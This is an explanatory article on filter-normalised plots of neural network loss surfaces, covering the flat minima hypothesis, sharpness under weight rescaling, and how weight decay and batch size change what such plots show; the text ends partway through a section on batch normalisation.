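# Filter-normalised plots of neural network loss surfaces, and what they show about generalisation

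## Loss surfaces, flat minima and the first attempts to plot them

A neural network computes its predictions from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A loss function scores each setting of these numbers, with a higher loss for worse predictions on a set of training examples. As a function of all the parameters, the training loss forms a surface over a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters, often millions. Nobody can view such a surface whole, but researchers can plot the loss on a one- or two-dimensional slice through it. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) introduced filter normalisation, the best-known method for making such slices, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. They reported that networks in flatter-looking valleys make fewer errors on new data. Researchers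 had first proposed that flatness matters about two decades earlier.

### Training loss, test error and the gap

Write θ for the whole list of parameters. With m training examples, each an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the training loss is

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where ℓ measures how badly the network with parameters θ predicts yᵢ from xᵢ. A minimum is a setting of θ from which no small change lowers the loss. Gradient descent approaches one by computing the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, taking a small step the opposite way, and repeating. A gradient over the full training set costs too much to compute at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random handful of examples, a minibatch. The batch size is the number of examples in the handful. Small batches give cheap and noisy estimates; large ones cost more and come closer to the true gradient.

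Networks are trained to do well on data they have not seen, so researchers hold some data back for testing. Test error is the share of these held-back examples that the network gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Many experiments on loss surfaces use CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) report a network that classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 89.24% of the test images correctly. Its test error was 10.76% and its generalisation gap 10.75 percentage points, which are close only because its training error was nearly zero. A network that gets 40% of both sets wrong has no gap but still performs poorly, so a quantity that predicts the gap need not predict the test error.

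### Curvature in two dimensions

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used a model small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, giving w₁w₂x. Train it to output 1 when x = 1, with squared error as the loss, and the surface is

L(w₁, w₂) = (1 − w₁w₂)².

Every point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises around such a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its diagonal entries are 2w₂² and 2w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 4w₁w₂ − 2. At the point (1, 1), all four entries equal 2, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and their sum, the trace, is 4.

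Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction. At (1, 1), the curvature is 4 in the direction that raises both weights equally and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. In general, a step of length s from a minimum, along a direction v of length 1, raises the loss by about ½s²·vᵀHv. A step of 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss by about 0.02 in the steep direction and 0.000025 in the flat one. At the origin the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the surface curves up in one direction and down in the other, which makes the origin a saddle point. At (10, 0.1) the model computes the same function as at (1, 1), but the larger eigenvalue is about 200, so curvature depends on the size of the weights as well as on the function the network computes.

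Real networks have a similar mixture on a far larger scale. In *Taylor Approximations*, his course notes from the University of Toronto, Grosse describes the usual pattern during training as some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many zeros, because an overparameterised network has directions that do not affect the loss. Even a sharp minimum is therefore flat in most directions.

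### Five parts of networks and their training

A convolutional layer, the standard building block for image networks, slides small grids of weights across its input. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel. In a layer with 16 incoming channels and 3×3 grids, one filter has 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 weights. In a fully connected layer, where each neuron receives every input, Li and colleagues count the weights on one neuron's inputs as a filter.

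*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a component that normalises each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed across the minibatch and all positions in the image. It then applies a learned scale and shift so that the layer keeps its full range of possible outputs. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights, so each update shrinks them slightly. Batch size also comes up often because it changes how noisy the updates are and how many of them fit into one pass over the data.

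In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that plain networks get worse beyond a certain number of layers, even on their own training data. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images, a plain network with 34 layers had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for one with 18. To fix this, they added skip connections. A skip connection adds the input x of a block of layers to the block's output, so the block computes F(x) + x and has to learn only the correction F. With skip connections, the deeper network did better, with an error of 25.03% against 27.88%. He and colleagues called the result a residual network, or ResNet, and the number in a name such as ResNet-56 is the number of layers. ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 is a small network, but its 0.85 million parameters still give it a loss surface in 850,000 dimensions.

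### The flat minima hypothesis

Large networks have many minima with almost the same low training loss, but some generalise to new data better than others. According to the flat minima hypothesis, the ones that generalise best tend to lie in wide, flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that networks at flat minima generalise better, and they set out the argument at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. A weight that must be specified as 0.7312 at a sharp minimum can be rounded to 0.7 at a flat one. Each time the tolerance on a weight doubles, its description gets one bit shorter. Networks at flat minima therefore have short descriptions,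 and according to the minimum description length principle, a formal relative of Occam's razor, models with short descriptions generalise better.

They built a training method on this, which minimises the training error plus a term for the number of bits the weights require. In one test they trained ten networks with it and ten with ordinary backpropagation, on 200 points of which about 5% were mislabelled at random. No method could get below 9.27% misclassification on this task. The ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and those trained with the new method at most 0.25 above it. This suggests that flatness helps, but the networks were tiny and the method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the gain might come as much from the smaller network as from the flatness.

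A second, now more popular intuition is that the test surface should resemble the training surface with small displacements, because the test loss comes from different examples of the same kind of data. Keskar and colleagues sketched this as two valleys, one wide and one narrow, with the test curve slightly to the side of the training curve. In one dimension, if the curvature at the minimum is h and the test curve is shifted by a distance s, the test loss at the trained point exceeds its own minimum by about ½hs². A shift of 0.1 therefore adds 0.005 to the test loss when the curvature is 1, and 0.5 when it is 100. The picture assumes that the shift is about equally large at both minima and that a unit of distance means the same thing at both, but neither assumption is obviously true for a network.

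### Large batches and sharp minima

For years the hypothesis had little to do with everyday practice, until Keskar and colleagues linked it to a problem practitioners knew well. Large batches let many processors share the work of one update, but networks trained with them tended to do worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues compared batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set, on six networks with five random starts each. They trained the networks with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes, until the loss stopped improving.

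| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 |
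| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks did fit the training data. Keskar and colleagues call the drop in the last column the "generalization gap", which is different from test error minus training error. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest training loss. With the larger of their two boxes, the large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times sharper than the small-batch ones, depending on the network. The loss rose steeply in only a small share of the directions around these solutions, around 5% in their example.

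Their explanation is that noise in small-batch gradients keeps knocking the parameters out of narrow valleys until they settle in one too wide to leave. In a further experiment that fits this account, they trained with small batches for some number of epochs (passes through the training data) and then switched to large ones. After an early switch the network still ended in a sharp minimum with poor accuracy, but after a late enough switch it reached a flat one with good accuracy.

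Another of their results fits the hypothesis less well. When they enlarged the training set with rotated, shifted and mirrored images, the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% test accuracy, better than the 63.05% of its small-batch counterpart. Yet much of its sharpness remained, at 271 compared with about 13 for the small-batch network trained without the extra images. The main experiment therefore shows that changing the batch size changes sharpness and test accuracy together under one training regime, but not that sharpness causes the errors. The hypothesis still spread quickly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017), which made the best-known case against it, described it as "gaining popularity".

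### Two ways to cut a slice

The simpler of the two plotting methods in use before 2018 follows a straight line. Choose two settings of the parameters, θ and θ′, and compute the loss at points along the line through them:

f(a) = L((1 − a)θ + aθ′).

At a = 0 the network has the parameters θ, at a = 1 it has θ′, and values outside that range extend the line past either end. Goodfellow and colleagues devised the plot to find out whether training has to get around obstacles. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the random starting point to the trained state, and they concluded that such tasks are "relatively easy to optimize". They did find a barrier between two separately trained networks, but their two-weight model shows that a curved path can avoid a barrier on the straight line. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, and the loss stays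 at zero along the hyperbola that joins them, while on the straight line between them it rises to 0.32 at (1.25, 1.25).

The smooth descent was partly a feature of small problems. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020), Frankle found that for larger, modern networks the loss stays high along most of the line and drops only near the end. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (2021), Vlaar and Frankle tested whether the shape of the loss along the line predicts test accuracy, mostly with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and judged it an unreliable guide. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and training on less data both gave a line without barriers, but accuracy improved with the pre-trained network and fell with less data.

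Keskar and colleagues used the same plot to compare the widths of two minima. They plotted the loss along the line through a small-batch solution and a large-batch solution of the same network, from a = −1 to a = 2. The valley around the large-batch solution was much narrower. Plots like this strongly influenced how people pictured the flat minima hypothesis.

Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, extended the method to two dimensions by plotting the loss between three or four points, such as a common starting point and the solutions that different optimisers reached from it. A region of higher loss separated the solutions of every pair of optimisers. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the valleys around Adam's solutions were wider than those around SGD's, even after Im and colleagues corrected for the distance each optimiser had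 travelled. Accuracy on held-out data did not differ between the optimisers. This is evidence against using the width of a valley to predict generalisation, though only for width along the few lines they plotted.

The other method needs just one trained network, θ*. Draw two random directions δ and η, each with one random number for every parameter, and plot

f(a, b) = L(θ* + aδ + bη)

over a grid of values of a and b. With a single direction the same formula gives a curve. The attraction is that the slice does not depend on a second solution or on the path that training took, so in principle it shows the surroundings of the minimum without favouring any direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried such a plane as a control. The loss barely varied across it, and they offered the plot as a reminder that their other pictures looked eventful because they had picked eventful directions.

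Surface plots also required a lot of computation. Each point on the grid requires a pass through the training set, so a 50 by 50 grid on CIFAR-10 takes 125 million evaluations of the network. Li and colleagues complained that earlier surface plots were coarse and covered small regions. They returned to random directions with finer grids, wider slices and a rule for setting the directions' length, so that two minima could be compared side by side. Keskar and colleagues had linked a difference in test accuracy to the widths of two valleys, while Im and colleagues had found valleys of different widths with no such difference. It was still unclear at that point whether the shape in such a plot indicates how well a network generalises.

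## Why plots with unscaled directions mislead

The weights of most modern networks can grow or shrink without changing what the network computes. The effect of a step of a given length depends on the size of the weights, but both of the older plotting methods treat it as the same at every minimum. Two copies of a network that differ only in the scale of their weights can therefore appear to have minima of very different widths, even though they make exactly the same errors on new data.

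### Three ways to rescale a network without changing it

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Multiplying the input by a positive factor α also multiplies the output by α (ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z)).

Without biases, a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes θ₂·ReLU(θ₁x), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of its two layers. Multiplying every weight in θ₁ by 10 makes the hidden layer's outputs ten times as large, and dividing every weight in θ₂ by 10 then restores the original final output. If the hidden layer has a bias, a constant added before the ReLU, that bias must also be multiplied by 10. In a deeper network, each hidden layer's bias must be multiplied by the product of the factors applied to the weights up to and including that layer.

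The same trade works for a single hidden unit. If the unit contributes w₂·ReLU(w₁·x + b) to the next layer, then for any α > 0

(w₂/α)·ReLU(αw₁·x + αb) = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x + b).

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Mechanics* that this symmetry arises at every hidden neuron. Each neuron has its own α, so a network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 1,000 independent factors. Rescaling a whole layer is the case in which all its neurons share the same α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all networks that can be reached from a given one by these rescalings the "ReLU scale orbit".

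Batch normalisation makes the size of a filter even less meaningful, because the filter can be rescaled without changing any other weights to compensate. Suppose a filter gives the values 2, 4 and 6 on three inputs. Multiply its weights by 10 and it gives 20, 40 and 60. The mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so after normalisation both sets of values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The match is not quite exact in practice, because implementations add a tiny constant to the variance. Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla (2015), in *Understanding symmetries in deep networks*, used this fact to show that the loss stays the same when the filters in such a network change size. The factor cancels before the activation function is applied, so this scale invariance does not require ReLUs, although Li and colleagues write that scale invariance applies only to networks that use them.

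The effect on curvature follows directly. If L(αw) = L(w) for every positive α, differentiating both sides twice with respect to w gives

H(αw) = H(w)/α².

Doubling a filter's weights cuts the curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter, and shrinking them to a tenth multiplies it by 100. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists other symmetries, including swaps of whole neurons and, for certain activation functions, rotations of a hidden layer. These preserve distances between parameter settings, so they don't change the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Rescaling distorts sharpness because it stretches some directions and squeezes others.

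### One function with two sharpnesses

Half the loss of the two-weight model makes the numbers easy to follow:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)².

At any point where θ₁θ₂ = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries θ₂² and θ₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its eigenvalues are 0 and θ₁² + θ₂². The parameter settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same function but have largest eigenvalues of 2 and 100.01.

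Suppose we plot a slice through each point along the same unscaled direction, which raises both weights by a. A step of a = 0.1 from (1, 1) takes the product of the weights to 1.21 and the loss to about 0.022. The same step from (10, 0.1) takes the product to 2.02 and the loss to about 0.52, so the valley looks far narrower there. Most of the difference comes from θ₂, which the step doubles at (10, 0.1) but raises by only a tenth at (1, 1). If we instead raise only θ₂, by 10% at each point, the product becomes 1.1 and the loss 0.005 in both cases.

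The point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 where training ends depends on the starting weights. Kunin and colleagues show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant in a model like this. Training that starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the difference is 0, ends at (1, 1). Training that starts at (10, 0) ends very close to (10, 0.1). The sharpness at the end is therefore determined by the starting weights and doesn't indicate how the model will do on new data.

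Sharpness has no upper limit in this example, but it does have a lower one, since θ₁² + θ₂² is never below 2 on the curve. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, prove the general version for networks without activation functions that predict a single number. If such a network has N layers and matches the best linear predictor w*, its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at least

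2N·a·‖w*‖^(2 − 2/N),

where a measures how much the data vary in the direction of w*. With other things equal, the flattest solution therefore gets sharper roughly in proportion to depth.

### What Dinh and colleagues proved

Dinh and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned these symmetries into a general argument against the flatness measures then in use. Their main tool is the scale transformation

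T_α: (θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α),

which applies to any ReLU network with one hidden layer, and to such a pair of layers inside a larger network. After the transformation, the part of the Hessian that belongs to θ₁ has shrunk by a factor of α², the part that belongs to θ₂ has grown by α², and the mixed entries are unchanged. In the two-weight model, α = 10 turns the diagonal entries 1 and 1 into 0.01 and 100.

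The largest eigenvalue can therefore be made arbitrarily large. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, it has a positive entry γ on its diagonal. If that entry belongs to θ₁, the transformation changes it to γ/α², which grows without limit as α approaches 0. If it belongs to θ₂, it grows without limit as α increases. The largest eigenvalue is never smaller than any diagonal entry, so it grows too, as does the trace. Looking at many eigenvalues instead of one does not help much, because in deeper networks suitable factors can make many of them large at once. If the Hessian has 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has 100 weights, at least 900 can exceed any chosen value.

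Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness by volume, which fails in the opposite way. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for these networks, the connected region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros. In the two-weight model, the loss is below 0.005 between the curves θ₁θ₂ = 0.9 and θ₁θ₂ = 1.1. The area of this band from θ₁ = 1 to θ₁ = T is 0.2·ln T, which grows without limit as T increases.

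The general proof starts with a small box of low loss around the minimum. The scale transformation maps the box to other regions where the loss is just as low. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the transformation can enlarge the box without limit. If they have the same number, the box keeps its volume, but the transformation can produce infinitely many copies that do not overlap, all inside one connected region of low loss. Every minimum is therefore infinitely flat when flatness is measured by the volume of this region, so the measure cannot distinguish minima that generalise well from those that don't.

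The measure that Keskar and colleagues used, the highest loss within a small box, has a similar weakness. If the first layer is shrunk until its size is below the radius of the search, and the second is enlarged to compensate, the search region includes a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is high. Around (10, 0.1), for example, a search of radius 0.1 reaches (10, 0), where the loss is 0.5. Keskar and colleagues also searched in random subspaces, and Dinh and colleagues were unable to show a similar problem with that variant in ordinary ReLU networks.

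Their last argument, which does not rely on symmetry, is that flatness has a definite meaning only once we have chosen how to parametrise the model. If we write θ = 10η and treat η as the weight, every curvature becomes 100 times as large, although the model is the same. A less uniform change of parameters can make one minimum flatter and another sharper, and so reverse their order.

### What survives the argument

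For every network that generalises well, there is another that generalises equally well and is arbitrarily sharp. Unscaled sharpness therefore cannot explain generalisation, but it could still correlate with generalisation among the networks people train, because Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp minima by hand and did not show that training finds them. Marion and Chizat describe one case where training avoids such minima. With more examples than input dimensions and small enough random initial weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps ends at a solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The factor is 4 if the data vary equally in all directions. However, all the solutions in that setting compute the same function, so the low sharpness does not improve performance on new data.

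The argument also does not rule out measures that give the same value to every rescaled copy of a network. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, obtained such a measure by normalising each network first. Starting from the first layer, they divided each hidden unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplied its outgoing weights by the same number, until every hidden unit had norm 1. They then scaled the last layer to a fixed overall norm, which does not change which class has the highest score. They compared solutions from ordinary SGD, a variant designed to find flatter minima, and a deliberately bad starting point that tends to produce sharp ones. Flatter solutions still generalised better. They measured flatness by the training error, not the loss, and ignored biases and batch-normalisation parameters when describing the surface, so the result is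 evidence for one particular version of the hypothesis.

Researchers disagree on how much it matters that a sharpness measure is invariant to rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient, since invariant measures differ in how well they track generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats it as desirable but not required, partly because rescaling is only one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish predicting generalisation from explaining it. A measure that changes under rescaling may still predict well among networks with weights of similar size, but it cannot explain why they generalise, because the rescaled copies generalise just as well.

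### How weight decay reverses the picture

Li and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs in ordinary training. They used VGG-9, a convolutional network without skip connections. It has seven convolutional and two fully connected layers, with batch normalisation after every layer except the last. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 128 and 8192, for the same number of epochs, and plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions. Then they repeated the experiment with weight decay.

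| Weight decay | Batch size | Test error | Weights, compared with the other batch size | Valley on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 7.37% | Larger | Wide |
| None | 8192 | 11.07% | Smaller | Narrow |
| 0.0005 | 128 | 6.00% | Smaller | Narrow |
| 0.0005 | 8192 | 10.19% | Larger | Wide |

Without weight decay, the small-batch minimum looks flatter than the large-batch one, as Keskar and colleagues had reported. With weight decay it looks sharper, but its test error is still lower by about four percentage points. Someone who had seen only one of these plots would conclude that flat minima generalise better or worse depending on which plot it was.

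In both cases the solution with the larger weights has the wider valley. Almost every layer of VGG-9 has batch normalisation, so the scale of its filter weights has almost no effect on its output. But a step of fixed length changes a small filter proportionally more than a large one.

The weights differ in size mainly because training with small batches takes more updates. One epoch on 50,000 images takes 391 updates with batches of 128 and 7 with batches of 8192. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the decay term in plain SGD multiplies the weights by 0.99995 at each update. Over 100 epochs at that learning rate, weight decay alone would reduce the weights to about 14% of their original size with the small batches and about 97% with the large ones.

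Without weight decay, weights grow with the number of updates, and Kunin and colleagues explain why. Changing the size of a filter before batch normalisation does not change the loss, so the gradient g has no component along the filter's weights w. It is at right angles to them, and by Pythagoras' theorem a step with learning rate η makes the filter longer:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

A filter of norm 1 that takes 100 such steps, each of length 0.1, ends with a norm of about 1.41. With weight decay, the norm settles where the shrinking balances this growth. When Kunin and colleagues checked the predicted norms on VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-9, the predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly. Li and colleagues' measurements also agree with this account, since the weight norms for the two batch sizes drift apart when plotted against epochs but change at the same pace when plotted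 against updates.

The same problem appeared on ResNet-56 with batches of 128 and 4096, so it is not limited to one network. The experiment shows that width along an unscaled line is a poor measure of flatness, not that flatness is irrelevant. It also casts doubt on earlier interpolation plots, including those of Keskar and colleagues, because differences in weight size could have produced some or all of the differences in width.

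### Lines from the start of training

Vlaar and Frankle found that the shape of the loss along the line from the random starting point to the trained network is as unreliable a guide to test accuracy as its shape along a line between two minima. They changed one part of the training at a time, usually with ten runs per setting. With their standard ResNet-18 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the loss plateaus and then drops late along the line, as Frankle had reported for modern networks.

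| Change to the training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight decay | No barrier, or a barrier in some runs | Worse |
| More weight decay | Plateau | Worse |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.01 | Plateau | Better than with 0.1 or 0.001 |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001 | No barrier | Worse than with 0.01 |
| Start from the top of an earlier run's barrier | No barrier | Better |
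| No batch normalisation | No barrier | Worse |

Both barrier-free lines and plateaus occur with better and worse accuracy. Weight decay also directly controls the shape here, but accuracy is highest at a weight decay of 0.0005 and falls on either side, while the plateau remains at higher weight decay. In another test, Vlaar and Frankle lowered the initial learning rate for individual blocks of layers that had barriers. This removed the barriers, but test accuracy fell substantially.

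Vlaar and Frankle also tested whether barriers appear when training moves the weights a long way. If so, the highest learning rate should have produced the least steady fall in loss, because higher rates move the weights further. Instead, the loss fell steadily at the highest and lowest rates but not at the middle one.

### Random directions without scaling

A random direction has the same weakness as a line between two solutions. It changes all weights by amounts of the same typical size, whether a weight is 2 or 0.002, so networks with large weights look flat. Li and colleagues plotted such slices around eight VGG-9 solutions, covering SGD and Adam, both batch sizes, and training with and without weight decay. They had to narrow the horizontal range from ±1 to ±0.2 to compare the valleys. Even then, sharpness did not match test error. They cite the small-batch solutions, where SGD's error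 was 6.00% with weight decay and 7.37% without, and Adam's was 7.80% with and 7.44% without. Their remedy, filter normalisation, makes the step for each filter proportional to that filter's size.

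## How a filter-normalised plot is made

A filter-normalised plot shows a random slice of the loss, f(a, b) = L(θ* + aδ + bη), centred on the trained network θ*. The only change from an ordinary random slice is that each filter in the directions δ and η is rescaled to have the same norm as the matching filter in θ*.

### The steps in order

Li and colleagues build the plot as follows:

1. Draw a direction d by picking one random number from a Gaussian distribution for every parameter of the trained network.
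2. Divide d into filters in the same way as the network. Write d_ij for the j-th filter of layer i in the direction and θ_ij for the network's own filter in that place. Replace each d_ij by d_ij · ‖θ_ij‖ / ‖d_ij‖, where the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. Set the entries of d that belong to batch-normalisation parameters to zero, so that these parameters keep their trained values across the whole plot.
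4. Draw and scale a second direction in the same way.
5. Choose a grid of values for a and b, and compute the training loss at each grid point.
6. Draw contours through points of equal loss, or plot the loss as a height.

The paper exempts only batch-normalisation parameters from the perturbation, but the code's instructions, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, also exempt biases.

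The two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular by chance, so the procedure has no step to make them so. Li and colleagues give the typical cosine of the angle between two Gaussian vectors in n dimensions as about √(2/(πn)). For ResNet-56, with 850,000 parameters, the cosine is about 0.0009, which puts the angle about a twentieth of a degree from a right angle.

If a filter's weights are all zero, its norm is also zero, so the direction scaled in step 2 does not move it. *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025) describes a network in which some layers start with zero weights, and warns that the usual scaling would leave those layers out of the plot. The paper instead bases the directions on gradient updates, not on the size of the weights.

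### One filter in numbers

A NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper found the word "filter" ambiguous and suggested a toy example. If a filter has four weights and norm 0.6, and the random vector drawn for it has norm 2, the scaling factor is 0.6/2 = 0.3.

| | Four weights | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter of the trained network | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Random draw | 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8 | 2.00 |
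| Random draw after scaling | 0.48, 0.24, 0.12, −0.24 | 0.60 |
| Filter at a = 0.1 | 0.348, −0.076, 0.112, 0.476 | 0.60 |
| Filter at a = 1 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.22, 0.26 | 0.86 |

A step of 1 is therefore a perturbation as large as the filter. At a = 0.1 the filter is still recognisable, but at a = 1 one weight has changed sign and another has roughly halved. In a filter with many weights, the random direction is nearly at right angles to the filter, so a step of 1 turns the filter by about 45 degrees and makes it about √2 times as long. At the corner (1, 1), the two perturbations together are √2 times as large as the filter. The edges of a typical plot therefore show the loss of heavily damaged networks, and only the middle shows the effect of small changes to the trained network.

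Multiplying the filter's weights by 10 raises its norm to 6 and the scaling factor to 3, and every row of the table except the unscaled draw grows tenfold. If a batch-normalisation layer follows the filter, it cancels this factor of 10, so the same random numbers give the same plot.

### Other scalings under the same name

Papers that cite Li and colleagues for their plotting method do not always scale the directions by filter. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on logic-gate networks, says it follows the same procedure but divides the whole direction by its own norm, so every direction has length 1 whatever the size of the weights. In a network as large as ResNet-56, a step of 1 would change a typical weight by only about 0.001, and the plots would have the same weakness as unscaled ones.

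*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), a different paper from the one by Dinh and colleagues, describes the scaling as multiplying the random numbers by the norm of the filter or layer, without mentioning division by ‖d_ij‖. A Gaussian draw for a filter of 144 weights has a norm of about 12, so without the division a step of 1 would be about twelve times as large as the filter. The same axis value can therefore mean very different step sizes in two such plots, and valley widths can't be compared without checking the formula. The paper's own argument depends little on this choice, because its experiments led to mostly the same conclusions without filter normalisation.

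### Settings that change the picture

The range of the axes has the most obvious effect on how a plot looks. If the loss rises as 5a², it climbs by 5 from the centre to the edge of a plot covering the usual range of −1 to 1, but by only 0.05 if the plot covers −0.1 to 0.1. On the same vertical scale, the valley looks flat in the second plot. Two plots are comparable only if they cover the same range with the same scaling.

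The grid spacing limits how much detail the plot can show. With 51 points between −1 and 1, neighbouring points are 0.04 apart, and the plot can miss a ridge narrower than that. Li and colleagues used a 51 by 51 grid for most of their contour plots. For their best-known picture, the jagged surface of ResNet-56 without skip connections, they used a 251 by 251 grid with a spacing of 0.008.

Finer grids take longer to compute. A 51 by 51 grid requires 2,601 passes over the training data, which took Li and colleagues about an hour for ResNet-56 on a workstation with four GPUs. A 251 by 251 grid requires 63,001 passes, about 24 times as many, so the same machine would need about a day. The points do not depend on one another, so several processors can share the work. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019), in *GradVis*, a toolbox for such plots, split the grid between GPUs and estimated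 that 96.8% of the work can run in parallel. By the standard formula for parallel speed-up, eight GPUs would then be about 6.5 times as fast as one, and the speed-up could not exceed about 31 times however many GPUs were used.

Using less data is the other way to save time. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues timed their tool on a 32-layer ResNet with two batches of 256 images at each point. A 10 by 10 grid took 13 seconds, a 50 by 50 grid 320 seconds, and a 100 by 100 grid 1,890 seconds. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) plots the loss on a single batch, kept fixed across the grid so that differences between points come only from the weights. However, the surface covers only a few examples, and its lowest point may not be where the full training loss is lowest. Li and colleagues' code leaves out the random cropping and flipping of images used in training,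 which would add noise to each point.

The vertical axis can change how a surface looks as much as the horizontal axes can. Li and colleagues drew their best-known surfaces on a logarithmic axis, and in their instructions for three-dimensional pictures they cap the loss at 10. At the centre of the plots, ResNet-56 has a training loss of 0.004 with skip connections and 0.192 without. Both look like zero on a linear axis that runs to 10, but they are far apart on a logarithmic axis because one is 48 times the other. A logarithmic axis also turns the bottom of a valley with very low loss into a deep funnel. Li and colleagues also suggest stretching the picture sideways in the rendering software if the surface looks like a needle. The apparent steepness of a rendered surface is therefore partly an aesthetic choice, and contour plots with labelled loss values are safer for comparisons.

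### Plotting again with new directions

A slice depends on its random directions, so Li and colleagues checked whether new directions change the picture. For VGG-9, they plotted the loss along ten different filter-normalised directions, and the curves had nearly the same shape. For ResNet-56 without skip connections, they repeated the two-dimensional plot several times. The hills and ridges changed visibly, but every plot was chaotic.

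This makes it unlikely that the contrast between smooth and chaotic surfaces came from a chance choice of directions. It doesn't justify interpreting a particular ridge, which may not appear with another pair of directions. Both checks also vary the directions around a trained network but not the training run, so they don't show how much the plot changes when the same architecture is trained again from another starting point. Li and colleagues also compared the plots by eye. The NeurIPS reviewer who had asked for a toy example called this an "eyeball based analysis" and asked for a more quantitative study.

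Later work sometimes shows several slices side by side. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, plots the loss in nine planes for each of two training objectives, using a different pair of random directions for each plane. The loss looked convex in these planes around the solutions, but some planes around the random starting point contained saddle points. Plotting nine planes takes nine times as much computation as plotting one, but it lets the reader see which features recur.

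### Batch normalisation away from the centre

During training, a batch-normalisation layer also keeps a running average of the means and standard deviations it computes from the minibatches. After training, the network normalises with these stored values, so that its output for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. PyTorch, the software library behind most plotting tools, calls these two settings train mode and eval mode.

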